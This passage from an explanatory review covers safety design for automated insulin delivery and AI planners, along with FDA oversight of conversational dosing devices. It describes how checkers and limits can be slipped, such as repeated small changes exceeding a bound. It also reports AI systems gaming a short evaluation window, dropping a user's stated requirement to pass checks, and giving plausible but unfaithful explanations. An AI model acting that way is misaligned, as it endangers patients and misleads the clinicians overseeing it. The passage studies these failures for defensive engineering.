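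The model makes this situation look less likely than it is. In the model, insulin goes straight into the blood, where half of any excess disappears in about seven and a half minutes, whereas insulin infused under the skin keeps acting for hours. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to add this delay and the sensor's delay to the model.

The bounds on the estimation errors are also weaker than "guarantee" implies, because they are set at three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.3% will exceed them, which is nearly one a day with a reading every five minutes.

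The controller performed well in simulation as long as the patients matched the model. Over three days and ten unannounced meals, it kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL the whole time, both in a standard patient and in one three times as sensitive to insulin. One rival, a linear model predictive controller, did the same in both patients but needed far more computation. Singh and colleagues then ran 300 three-day simulations, varying the main constants by up to 30% and meal times by up to an hour, and glucose never left the range.

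They also tested the controller on a more realistic simulator with 13 quantities and six virtual patients. Without meals, glucose was in range 99.65% of the time on average, and three of the six patients went above 180 at some point. With three meals a day, the average fell to 93.4%, and all six patients went above 180. No patient's glucose fell below 70 in either test. These are good results for a system without meal announcements, but with meals, glucose was still outside the range that the theorem guarantees for the simpler model for about 95 minutes a day on average.

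The theorem no longer applies when a real patient falls outside the model. The patient might have an infection, eat an unusually large meal, or have a loose tube, which would make insulin enter the body at a different rate from the one the pump delivers. The controller would keep dosing by the same equations, which have no step for detecting that they no longer describe the patient.

### GlucOS

Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built *GlucOS*, an open-source insulin system that does check for this. They also designed it on the assumption that its machine-learning model and its *driver*, the software that communicates with the pump, may be wrong or even malicious.

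A small trusted program, the BioKernel, runs every five minutes. A neural network outside the BioKernel proposes an insulin rate based on predicted glucose, and a simple controller inside it calculates a rate from only current readings and past insulin. The BioKernel compares the two over the previous three hours and lets the neural network exceed the simple controller by at most three hours' worth of background insulin.

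The reasoning is that all correct algorithms eventually give about the same total insulin, so a good prediction mainly changes the timing. With background insulin of 1 unit an hour, the neural network could be 3 units ahead. If the expected meal never came, the pump could compensate by withholding background insulin for three hours. Glucose might still go low in the meantime, because 3 units can lower it by 150 mg/dL.

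A second check compares each command the driver sends to the pump with what the BioKernel ordered. If the driver adds, changes or drops a command, the system rejects further commands and hands control to the user. If the driver drops an order to cancel a dose, the BioKernel first cancels the dose itself. The team tested this check with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, and it detected every manipulation.

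The third check, called a *biological invariant*, compares the patient's actual change in glucose with the change that the system's calculations predict. If glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than predicted, the pump stops insulin. If this lasts more than two hours, the system alerts the user and switches to manual mode.

For the formal verification, the team translated the key functions into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved properties of the insulin delivery path and the security checks. They also proved that the biological invariant holds if sensor errors stay within the manufacturer's stated bounds, and they found and fixed nine bugs in the process. The core algorithms were correct, and the bugs were in places such as the user settings, which had subtle effects on those algorithms.

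The proofs apply to the Dafny version. The team converted the code by hand, line by line, back to Swift, the language the phone runs, and used ordinary tests to check that the two versions matched. They also assumed that the phone's operating system, the sensor and the pump hardware were free of attacks.

In simulations of 21 virtual patients, the team made the neural network output ten times the correct insulin dose. Without the limit, time in range fell from 88% to zero, and the patients' glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL the whole time. With the limit, time in range was 78%. When the neural network worked properly, the limit lowered time in range by less than two percentage points.

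Seven people used GlucOS, but only one used it to control insulin. In one reported week with the neural network, this person's time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% on the simple controller, and time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero. One week of data from one person, whose glucose control was already excellent, isn't enough to establish that the neural network helped.

The same person's records are more informative about the biological invariant. Over 90 days, glucose fell faster than expected 9% of the time. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes, so the system never reached the two-hour limit for manual mode. In the one week the team reviewed in detail, exercise explained all five episodes of half an hour or more. The check therefore detects real physiological changes, such as those from exercise, but it also interrupts insulin often.

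The other six were students who used only the system's alerts for two months. GlucOS fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and warns the user if glucose is likely to be low within 15 minutes. Time below 70 mg/dL fell for all six students, from an average of 2.7% to 1.6%, although they already had ordinary low-glucose alarms. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the students paying more attention while it ran.

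### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by scoring the results of its actions. "Safe" versions also restrict or penalise dangerous results during training. Using a simulated balancing pole, Phan and colleagues found that the way a developer handles dangerous actions makes a large difference. When the baseline controller replaced each dangerous action and the learner trained on the replacement, the finished controllers proposed dangerous actions in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers that were instead penalised for each dangerous action proposed none.

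A controller that is safe in training may not be safe for a different patient. Kwon, Lamp and Feng tested this with eight safe-learning algorithms in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They covered type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without a pump, in children, adolescents and adults. For each combination, they trained a controller on one virtual patient and tested it on nine others for seven simulated days.

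Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time in their training patients. In new patients, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and all seven missed the training targets of more than 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on an index of glucose risk. The eighth kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both groups.

Training on a single patient is a harsh test, and a manufacturer would normally use many. The simulation was easy in other ways. The controllers had data on meals scheduled up to three hours ahead and could recommend food as well as insulin, and the virtual patients always followed their advice unless a safety rule blocked it.

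Kwon and colleagues then added a runtime check called a shield. A neural network forecasts glucose for each of the controller's most likely actions, and the shield makes an action less likely if its forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and orders carbohydrate.

They also proved that if the forecast has a given probability of never overestimating glucose by more than 10 mg/dL, an action that passes the 80 mg/dL check has at least that probability of keeping glucose at or above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period. However, the proof doesn't cover everything the working shield allows. The shield only discourages actions that fail the check, so the controller can still choose one. The shield also turns off the forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there caused repeated, unnecessary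 corrections.

The shield restored much of the lost safety, but not for every algorithm. In type 1 diabetes, only one of the eight algorithms met both training targets on new patients without the shield, and six did with it. The average gain in time in range across all eight was 4.5 percentage points. The paper gives about 6, which is roughly the average excluding the two algorithms that got slightly worse. The largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where two algorithms improved by about 14 points. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, time in range improved for all eight, but glucose became more variable for three of them.

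A simpler shield with fixed rules for glucose and insulin on board often made glucose control worse. It gave large insulin corrections for high glucose, which caused lows, and then called for food, which raised glucose again. The fixed rules sometimes did better than the forecasting shield when the underlying controller was very poor, because the forecasting shield can only choose among actions that are already likely under the controller's policy.

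All of this happened in simulation, and Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong. A shield for home use would therefore need testing with the missed and mistimed meals common in real life.

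## Adding an AI planner above the controller

Dose limits and shields check each dose as it comes. An AI planner can change the settings from which the pump calculates those doses, and a wrong setting can produce doses that pass every check. Suppose a planner reviews two weeks of readings for the adult in the insulin example, whose correct carbohydrate ratio is 10 g per unit, and proposes 6 g per unit instead:

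- dose for a 60 g meal at the proposed ratio: 60 ÷ 6 = 10 units
- dose the meal needs: 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units
- unwanted lowering: 4 surplus units × 50 mg/dL per unit = 200 mg/dL

A pump that lets its user take 10 units for a 100 g meal would also deliver 10 units at every 60 g meal.

### Four designs

How much harm the proposal can do depends on what the planner may do with it.

| What the planner may do | What the person still does | What the controller still ensures | What the checker still ensures |
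|---|---|---|---|
| Explain readings and doses | Makes every decision | Correct doses from settings the planner can't change | Nothing, unless it also screens the text |
| Propose a setting for approval | Approves or refuses each change | Correct doses from the approved setting | No proposal outside a plausible range reaches the person |
| Change settings within limits | Sets the limits and reviews changes later | Correct doses from a setting that perhaps nobody has reviewed | Every setting stays within its limits |
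| Issue doses through a checker | Supervises and takes over | Safe delivery only when it replaces the planner as a fallback | Every dose obeys the checker's rules |

"Correct" means only that the arithmetic is right. A controller with a ratio of 6 g per unit will divide 60 by 6 perfectly.

A planner that only gives explanations might tell a patient why their glucose was high on Tuesday evening. A wrong explanation does not change how the pump works, but a patient who reads that their insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio is too weak may change it themselves. They would then be treating the explanation as a proposal, one that no clinician has reviewed.

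When the planner makes proposals, the main protection is that the clinician can refuse them. A checker can help by rejecting a jump from 10 to 6 or marking it as unusual. It probably can't find out that the patient doses 20 minutes into each meal, but the clinician can by asking the patient.

When a planner changes settings by itself, no one reviews each change, so safety depends more on the limits. If the planner issues doses, the checker is the last safeguard before the patient. In GlucOS, for example, Venugopalan and colleagues let a neural network choose the insulin rate but keep the total insulin close to what a simple controller would give.

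Du and Chan find the same pattern in control systems generally, with engineers able to give weaker guarantees the more tightly they connect a language model to the fast loop. The strongest guarantees come from a use not listed in the table, in which the model helps write control software or formal requirements before release and engineers verify the result by ordinary methods. An insulin company could use a language model this way without putting one in the product.

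### Small changes that add up

An obvious limit for a planner that changes settings by itself is 10% per change. A single change could then lower a carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit to no less than 9 g per unit, which would deliver only about 0.7 units too much insulin for a 60 g meal.

The limit fails if the planner can use it repeatedly. After n changes of 10% in the same direction, the ratio is 10 × 0.9ⁿ:

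| Changes | Ratio (g per unit) | Dose for 60 g (units) | Surplus (units) | Unwanted lowering (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 70 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 112 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 157 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 208 |

Five permitted changes move the ratio past 6 g per unit, which the limit was supposed to prevent. At one change a week, this takes about a month.

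Low readings should make the planner stop, but the controller can hide this warning by keeping glucose fairly normal, as it hid the warning for the ventilated patient with failing lungs. If background insulin runs at 1 unit an hour, the controller can offset the surplus from the first change by withholding background insulin for 40 minutes. Offsetting the surplus from two changes takes about 85 minutes. If late meal doses were causing the original highs, the highs will still be there at the next review, and the planner will lower the ratio again.

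The planner therefore needs a bound on the total change as well. For example, it might be allowed to move the ratio between 9 and 11 g per unit but need the clinician's approval to go further. The range has to stay centred on the 10 g per unit that the clinician last approved, because a range that moved with the current setting would only repeat the 10% limit.

Even a bounded ratio doesn't fully bound the harm, because the surplus grows with the meal. At 9 g per unit, a 100 g meal gets 1.1 units too many, enough to take glucose from 110 to about 54 mg/dL. Changes to different settings also combine. Suppose the planner lowers the ratio, the correction factor and the target by 10% each, to 9 g per unit, 45 mg/dL per unit and 99 mg/dL. For a 60 g meal with glucose at 160:

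- correct dose: 60 ÷ 10 + (160 − 110) ÷ 50 = 7 units
- dose after the changes: 60 ÷ 9 + (160 − 99) ÷ 45 = 8 units

The extra unit lowers glucose to about 60 mg/dL, even though every setting is within its own limit. A better checker would calculate the doses that the new settings give for several meals, including a large one, and limit those doses as well as the individual settings.

### Settings that never settle

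A planner can also cause trouble by acting on old information. Suppose the right ratio is 10 g per unit and the pump is set to 10.8. At each review the planner corrects the whole error it finds, but it uses data from before its previous change. If e is the error in the ratio, then:

next e = current e − previous e

If the ratio is 10.8 at two consecutive reviews, it then goes to 10, 9.2, 9.2, 10, 10.8 and 10.8, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The patient alternates between too little insulin and too much. Every change is smaller than 10% and the ratio never leaves the range from 9 to 11, so neither limit stops the cycle. Waiting for data collected after the last change would fix the problem at the next review. Correcting only half the error each time would also work, though more slowly.

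*Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri, 2026) studies this question for a planner that uses no language model. Once a day, the algorithm adjusts two settings of an insulin controller. One determines how cautious the controller is about insulin that is still acting, and the other scales its background insulin rate. The algorithm scores each day for glucose lows, glucose highs and emergency carbohydrate, estimates which direction would improve the score, and takes a small step that way. It also has to vary the settings slightly to learn how they affect the patient. If a step would take the settings outside a fixed allowed range, the algorithm uses the nearest allowed settings instead.

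Kashani and colleagues warn that repeated updates of this kind can destabilise the loop. They prove that the settings converge on the best values if the steps are small enough. The proof assumes that each day's meals and activity repeat exactly, that the algorithm has exact information about how risk responds to the settings, and that the effects of earlier conditions fade. They estimate that these effects fade within four to six hours, so a day between changes is reasonable. On irregular days, the settings only get close to the best values. In 100 simulated adults with varying meals and insulin sensitivity, time in range rose by 2% after 4 weeks and 4% after 17. The gain is modest for four months of adjustment, but engineers can analyse the algorithm's step size.

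A language model has no such step size. Du and Chan write the setting it chooses as the ideal setting plus an error. The effect on the controller's command then has a simple limit:

change in command ≤ L × size of the error

L measures how sensitive the command is to the setting. For a 60 g meal, the dose at a ratio of r is 60 ÷ r, so an error of 1 g in the ratio changes the dose by roughly 60 ÷ r² units. That is 0.6 units near a ratio of 10 and 1.7 units near 6. The change grows without limit as the ratio approaches zero, so L exists only if the ratio has a minimum. With a minimum of 9, L is 0.74 units per gram.

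If the loop would be stable with ideal settings and the model's error has a known bound, the system should stay within a band around its normal behaviour. The band gets wider with larger errors and longer gaps between updates. Du and Chan offer this as a template for a proof. The proof still lacks the error bound, because a language model can be confidently wrong and its stated confidence is a poor guide to its real error rate. Hard limits can impose a bound from outside. But Du and Chan found that researchers have done little to analyse stability when a model keeps changing targets or switching modes, and the oscillating ratio shows why hard limits don't guarantee stability.

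Lost messages are an easier problem, since the controller can usually keep its last values. But if the planner raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL for a bike ride and loses its connection before lowering it, the target would stay raised after the ride. Temporary settings should therefore have an expiry time that the controller enforces by itself.

### Trying a plan on a virtual patient

A planner's proposal can go through a simulation before it reaches the patient. *CPS-LLM* (Banerjee, Maity and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that researchers at Arizona State University built around this idea. The system generates plans for using an artificial pancreas, such as how much insulin to take for a meal and when to change the target.

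The system works in five steps:

1. A neural network estimates the patient's personal constants, such as how fast insulin spreads through the body, from recent data.
2. A language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, uses them to forecast insulin on board. The team had fine-tuned it on examples of this task.
3. Google's Bard chatbot turns the user's request and the forecast into a plan.
4. A simulator runs the plan on a virtual patient with the same constants.
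5. If the plan meets a safety rule, the system carries it out. Otherwise, the system reports the problem to the user.

The safety rule allows glucose to be below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of the time. This limit comes from clinical targets for long-term control and is rather loose for approving a single plan. Over a day it allows almost an hour of low glucose, and it doesn't distinguish 68 mg/dL from 40.

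Banerjee and colleagues also tried Llama 2 without fine-tuning. They gave it six worked examples, all consistent with subtracting insulin on board, and then asked it for the dose to cover 45 g of carbohydrate with a ratio of 5 g per unit and 2 units on board. The model added the insulin on board and output 11 units. They describe this as 2 units too many, but their formula gives 45 ÷ 5 − 2 = 7 units, so the excess is 4.

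In another test, the user was eating 7 g to avoid a low and had 3 units on board. The model again added the insulin on board, and its output called 1.4 "less than 1" and suggested that the user might take no insulin. This advice was right, although the reasoning behind it was nonsense. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and current models are much better at arithmetic, so these mistakes now matter less than the way the model presented both answers, as ordinary calculations.

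The main comparison used 218 simulated meals of 7 to 50 g. The full system gave the safest glucose control. A standard dose calculator came second, and the language model without fine-tuning caused the most hypoglycaemia. The fine-tuned model's forecasts of insulin on board differed from the simulator's by about 6%. However, all the meals were for one virtual patient, and none was as large as the 60 g meal in the running example.

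The check also has a weakness, because the plan and the simulation use the same estimated constants. If the estimate of insulin on board is 1 unit too low, as in the injection-pen example, the simulation repeats the plan's error and predicts that glucose will settle at 110 mg/dL when it will fall to 60. A more independent check would use a separate estimate, or repeat the simulation with a range of constants and reject the plan if any of them led to low glucose.

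The length of the simulation also matters. *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management* (Khanna, Francon and Miikkulainen, 2024) describes a planner trained on about 30 days of data from one patient, with a language model added so that users could ask it questions. The planner recommended carbohydrate, background insulin and injections, and was scored on glucose and injected insulin over the next hour only. It learned to recommend no carbohydrate, almost no injections and far more background insulin than the patient had used.

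This strategy scored well because the evaluation covered only an hour, which is too short for the lack of food and the extra insulin to cause low blood sugar. Khanna and colleagues recognised the problem and expect longer evaluations to produce different strategies. Insulin can act for up to eight hours, so a simulation used to approve a plan should run at least that long.

### Requirements written as logic

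"Keep glucose safe" is too vague for a program to check. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for stating what must be true of a changing quantity, and when. Two requirements for the hours after a meal might be:

- □[0, 8 h] (glucose ≥ 70): at every moment in the next eight hours, glucose is at least 70 mg/dL
- □[3 h, 8 h] (glucose ≤ 180): at every moment from three to eight hours after the meal, glucose is at most 180 mg/dL

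The square means "always" and a diamond, ◇, means "at some point", and the two are easy to confuse. If someone writes the second requirement as ◇[0, 3 h] (glucose ≤ 180), a patient who starts the meal at 110 mg/dL meets it immediately, even if their glucose then climbs to 400.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic to check plans for groups of machines such as trucks, drones and robot arms. A language model turns a request into a plan and a set of formal requirements. One program checks for contradictions between the plan and the requirements, such as a robot arm that starts unloading a truck before it arrives. If it finds none, another program searches for a way to carry out the plan within each machine's physical limits. If the search fails, the language model revises the plan using a report of which requirement failed and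 which tasks were involved.

The researchers ran each of 28 tasks five times. With GPT-5, 87.9% of the runs produced a workable plan that did what the user had asked. This rate fell to 73.6% without the check for contradictions, to 63.6% when the model was told only that something had gone wrong, and to 54.3% without replanning after a failed search. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the model exactly what was wrong with its plan. A checker that only blocks bad plans would keep the machines safe but leave the user without a plan far more often.

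The plan passed every formal check in 128 of 140 runs (91.4%), but in five of those 128, it didn't do what the user wanted. Dai and colleagues describe a request for two trucks to drive to their destinations at the same time. After a report that the trucks would collide, the model sometimes sent them one after the other. The new plan was safe and met all the written requirements, but the model had dropped the user's request that the trucks drive at the same time.

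A diabetes planner could do the same. If a user asks for help with a large dinner followed by a run, and the simulation predicts a low, the planner might solve the problem by leaving out the run. The user would then go running while following a plan that assumes no run. Because the same model writes both the plan and the requirements, both can contain the same misunderstanding, which a consistency check can't find. Showing the user a plain summary of the plan's assumptions would help.

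None of the test scenes was medical. The checking program had exact models of how each machine moves, and no comparable model of a patient exists. Successful runs with GPT-5 also took more than five minutes on average, which is fine for changing a ratio but much too slow for responding to falling blood pressure.

### A language model that chooses doses

LLM-T1D, an insulin controller from July 2026, puts a language model much closer to the patient. Sarkar started with a "teacher", a neural network that learned through reinforcement learning to dose virtual patients. It received up to 1,000 points at each step for keeping glucose in a low-risk range and lost 15,000 if glucose fell to 39 mg/dL or below. It also learned to predict glucose, and it simulated the short-term effects of possible doses before choosing one.

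A program then converted the teacher's experience into text. Each example gave the current glucose, its trend, recent readings, insulin on board and the dose the teacher chose. Sarkar fine-tuned two open 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to reproduce the doses. The models also write an explanation for each dose. The teacher was a neural network that gave no reasons for its doses, so the models could not learn their explanations from it. Each explanation is plausible, but it may have little to do with how the teacher or the model arrived at the dose.

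Sarkar accordingly writes that the explanation is "not treated as evidence of safety". The language model can't command the pump directly, and a deterministic safety layer, which always gives the same output for the same input, checks each dose:

- If the dose would take insulin on board above the patient's maximum, the layer reduces it.
- If glucose is near the low range, for example below 100 mg/dL, and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, the layer blocks everything except background insulin.

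A separate detector checks whether the model's explanation matches its recommended insulin dose. If the model writes that glucose is falling rapidly but recommends a large dose, the system discards the recommendation, switches to a low preset background rate and alerts a person. The detector catches contradictions, but it would miss a wrong dose with a matching wrong explanation.

The tests used ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents, with 100 random days each and 180 g of unannounced carbohydrate a day. In adults, the Llama version had better time in range but more catastrophic failures than a conventional baseline with meal announcements. In adolescents, it did worse on both measures, with 64.3% time in range compared with 70.2% for the baseline, and a failure rate of 1.48% compared with zero.

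The language models improved on their teacher. The Llama version's failure rate was 1.60% in adults and 1.48% in adolescents, compared with 2.79% and 4.93% for the teacher. Sarkar suggests that converting doses into text smooths out extreme decisions. However, Sarkar's description of a "standalone" algorithm suggests that the teacher ran without the safety layer. If so, the safety layer could equally explain the improvement. Sarkar also describes the results as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier paper on the teacher's method, so it is unclear which figures come from new simulations.

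A human evaluation of 100 scenarios found that more than 90% of the explanations were consistent with the sensor data. One published example shows how hard consistency is to judge. Glucose is 165 mg/dL, the input labels the trend as "falling", and the model describes a fast downward trend and suggests a snack if it continues. The earlier readings are listed as 150, 130 and 200. In another example, glucose is "rising" at 195 and the earlier readings are 180, 165 and 150, so that list must run from newest to oldest. Read the same way, the readings in the "falling" example show glucose climbing from 130 to 165. The order may differ between the two examples, but the explanation was rated "outstanding" in the evaluation, and a patient would probably have believed it too.

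Since explanations can't establish safety, it depends heavily on the checker, and fixed rules can miss many hazards. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) tested simulated insulin systems under faults and attacks. A method based only on rules prevented the resulting hazards 50.9% of the time, and one based only on data did so 52.7% of the time. The paper's own method, which combined safety rules with learned glucose predictions, reached 92.8%. Better rules might have narrowed the gap, but a manufacturer can't assume a checker is adequate just because each of its rules is sensible.

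*SafeOrchestrate* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for language models that operate smart homes, greenhouses and factory equipment. According to the paper, a passed check establishes only that an action is allowed in the state the system last measured, not what the action will do physically. The prototype measures the state once for each goal and not again between actions. An insulin checker built this way could make a serious mistake. Suppose the maximum insulin on board is 8 units, and the planner orders 6 units for a meal and 3 as a correction. If the checker still has insulin on board recorded as zero when it checks the second dose, both doses pass and the patient gets 9 units.

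Ashfaq and colleagues included no safety constraints in their tests, so their good results show that the system chose the right actions for each request, but not how well it blocks dangerous ones.

### A planner that corrects a surgical robot

In most of the insulin designs, a simpler and better-understood component protects the patient from the planner's mistakes. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical system in which the planner instead corrects mistakes in the layer below it.

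The robot performs the clipping and cutting part of gallbladder removal. The planner uses camera images to choose an instruction, which it gives in ordinary language. The instruction is usually a task, such as grabbing the gallbladder, but if something has gone wrong it is a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A second neural network turns the instruction into movements. In one recorded case, the clip applier was about to close on two tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one.

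The team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then showed how to recover. Recovery matters because errors accumulate over a long procedure. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of what appear to be the same demonstrations, divides this part of the operation into 17 tasks. If each task succeeded 99% of the time and the robot could not recover from a failure, it would complete all 17 only 84% of the time.

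The robot completed the procedure without human help on all eight gallbladders that it had not encountered in training, which is impressive because soft tissue varies from one animal to the next. With only eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%, at the 95% confidence level. The experiments were also *ex vivo* (on organs outside a living body), so there was no breathing to move the tissue and no real bleeding. The robot did cope with red dye that the team used as a substitute for blood.

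People can correct the robot by speaking to it. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* gives "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example, and reports that the system learns from such feedback. A surgeon can therefore easily make small corrections without taking over the instruments. However, the same neural network processes the surgeon's words and produces the robot's movements, so speech can't replace a stop control that works independently of that network.

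Both layers of the robot learned from demonstrations, and neither offers the kind of guarantee a verified controller can. Spoken correction also takes a second or two, which may be too long once the scissors have started to close. In patients, it would be safer for the robot to hold still before each cut until the surgeon confirms that the clips are in place and that it has the right tube. If the robot keeps learning from surgeons' corrections in the hospital, the planner will gradually diverge from the version the manufacturer tested.

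## What the FDA asks of devices that use language models

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin product from a Californian company of the same name that patients can report to by voice or chat. It sets the insulin dose that adults with type 2 diabetes inject and adjusts it over time. It doesn't control a pump, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it, but its clearance is the closest public precedent for a conversational insulin planner.

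### What UpDoc's agent may do

The clinician makes the main decisions. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician uses a web portal to enter the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the glucose targets. The clinician also specifies what should happen if the patient reports certain symptoms or a high or low glucose level that isn't an emergency.

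Software in the cloud then calculates each new dose from this plan, using the patient's glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the doses they actually took. According to the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, a dose can change by at most 20% at a time unless the clinician chooses another limit, and it can increase every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. Starting from 20 units, four increases of 20% at three-day intervals would bring the dose to 41 units in 12 days. The clinician's maximum dose prevents repeated increases from adding up in this way. The dose can decrease daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

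The conversational agent collects the patient's data and passes on the results. It can tell the patient to take a new dose, eat something sweet, check their glucose, contact the clinician or seek medical attention, all according to the clinician's plan. The agent records whether a symptom is present but doesn't interpret it. If the plan covers the symptom, the software may change the dose or lock itself. Otherwise, it always locks and sends the patient for medical attention. This is a sensible way to handle open-ended conversation, because the software stops after an unexpected remark instead of improvising an answer. Taken literally, though, the rule would also make the software lock when a patient mentions an unrelated symptom, such as a sore knee.

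Fixed dosing rules can't protect the patient from a misheard number. Suppose the plan averages three morning readings and targets 80 to 130 mg/dL. All three readings are 115, but the agent mishears "one fifteen" as "one fifty". One mistake raises the average to 127, which is still within the range. Two raise it to 138, and the software may then increase a dose that was already right. Reading each number back to the patient would catch most of these errors. The public documents don't say how often the agent mishears patients.

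The company submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and human factors studies with patients and clinicians. It did no clinical testing. Instead, it argued that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with typed input, and the FDA agreed within three months. (Legally, both products come under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function, which the FDA also uses for some drug dose calculators.)

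The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets the company make certain changes without a new submission. The agency's summary announces six categories of change but lists five:

- default values and clinical definitions, including the highest dose a clinician can enter
- new insulin products and their dose ranges
- new dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting
- the user interface, including other languages
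- new ways to enter data, such as another glucose sensor

Some of these changes are bigger than they sound. Carbohydrate counting would expose patients to entry errors, such as typing 70 g for a 60 g meal. A new language could have number words that are as easy to confuse as "fifteen" and "fifty". The plan requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic and every automated test to pass before release. It doesn't list replacing the model behind the agent as a permitted change.

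Neither document mentions a language model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, treats UpDoc as a cleared language-model device. But in September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The FDA may regard the agent as just another way to enter data, because fixed rules calculate the dose. Either way, we can infer little from UpDoc about how the agency would treat a planner whose language model chooses the carbohydrate ratio.

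### The Stanford trial

UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, had helped test the idea at Stanford several years earlier. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues published the trial in JAMA Network Open in 2023. They recruited 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust basal insulin, a slow-acting insulin injected once a day. For eight weeks, half used a voice assistant on a smart speaker that asked about their glucose and insulin and told them how to adjust their dose under a protocol from their clinician. The other half received usual care.

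The voice group took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, while the usual-care group's median was longer than the 56-day trial. Thirteen of the 16 people in the voice group reached their glucose goal, compared with four of 16 in usual care. Average fasting glucose fell by about 46 mg/dL in the voice group and rose by 23 mg/dL in the usual-care group.

These differences are large for such a small trial, so frequent automatic adjustment quite likely works better than waiting for the next appointment. The trial provides much weaker evidence about safety. Even if none of the 16 voice users had a severe low, the true rate over eight weeks could be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level. The trial also supports the cleared product less well than the dosing approach, because it covered only once-daily insulin, while UpDoc supports 14 insulin products and several injections a day. It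 began in 2021, before today's conversational models existed, so it didn't measure how often a current model mishears or misleads a patient.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from 18 August 2026, shows what the agency is worried about and which kinds of evidence it is considering. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it doesn't set expectations for future submissions.

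*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that traditional software testing uses a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but that the range for generative AI may be too large for this to be practical. The FDA is therefore considering an approach modelled on how medicine assesses doctors, with exams first and then supervised practice. It would assess the finished device that users receive, including its prompts, safeguards and screens, and a high score for the underlying model would not be enough.

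The amount of evidence a device needs would depend on how independently the function acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from providing non-directive information, to providing information that directs someone's action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe.

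The FDA's examples, which Innolitics describes, show that the axes are separate. Advice on adjusting basal insulin is only information, but it ranks high because a mistake could be serious. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The first axis is a continuum, and wording alone doesn't determine where a device falls on it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can direct action without using words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A chat can also begin with general information and gradually move to instructions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering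 whether functions for patients carry more risk than the same functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an output's reliability.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with probability and severity in ISO 14971. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because more independence makes a person less likely to catch a mistake without changing how often the planner makes one. A supervised planner with poor judgement could easily be more dangerous than an autonomous planner with good judgement.

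### Where the insulin planner would fall

Suppose the planner in the running example uses a language model. If it can choose any carbohydrate ratio, it belongs near the severe end of the consequence axis, because a ratio as strong as 6 g per unit could cause severe hypoglycaemia. Limiting the ratio to between 9 and 11 g per unit moves the planner lower on the axis, but not to the bottom, because the dose for a large meal could still cause hypoglycaemia.

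Its position on the other axis depends on what it is allowed to do with the ratio. The FDA hasn't matched types of evidence to positions on the grid, so the last column here is an inference from the agency's general approach.

| Independence | What the planner does | Evidence that would plausibly follow |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Reports that glucose went above 180 mg/dL after 11 of the last 14 dinners | Tests of accuracy and clarity, and a trial run on old patient records |
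| Action-directing information | Proposes 9 g per unit to the clinician | The same, plus a silent trial in a working clinic and a comparison of clinicians' decisions with and without the proposals |
| Action under clinician supervision | Changes the ratio between 9 and 11 by itself, and the clinician can reverse the change | The same, plus tests of multi-step behaviour and a prospective study that counts low glucose |
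| Fully autonomous action | Changes the ratio without any clinician review | A randomised trial long enough to include many successive changes, and close monitoring after release |

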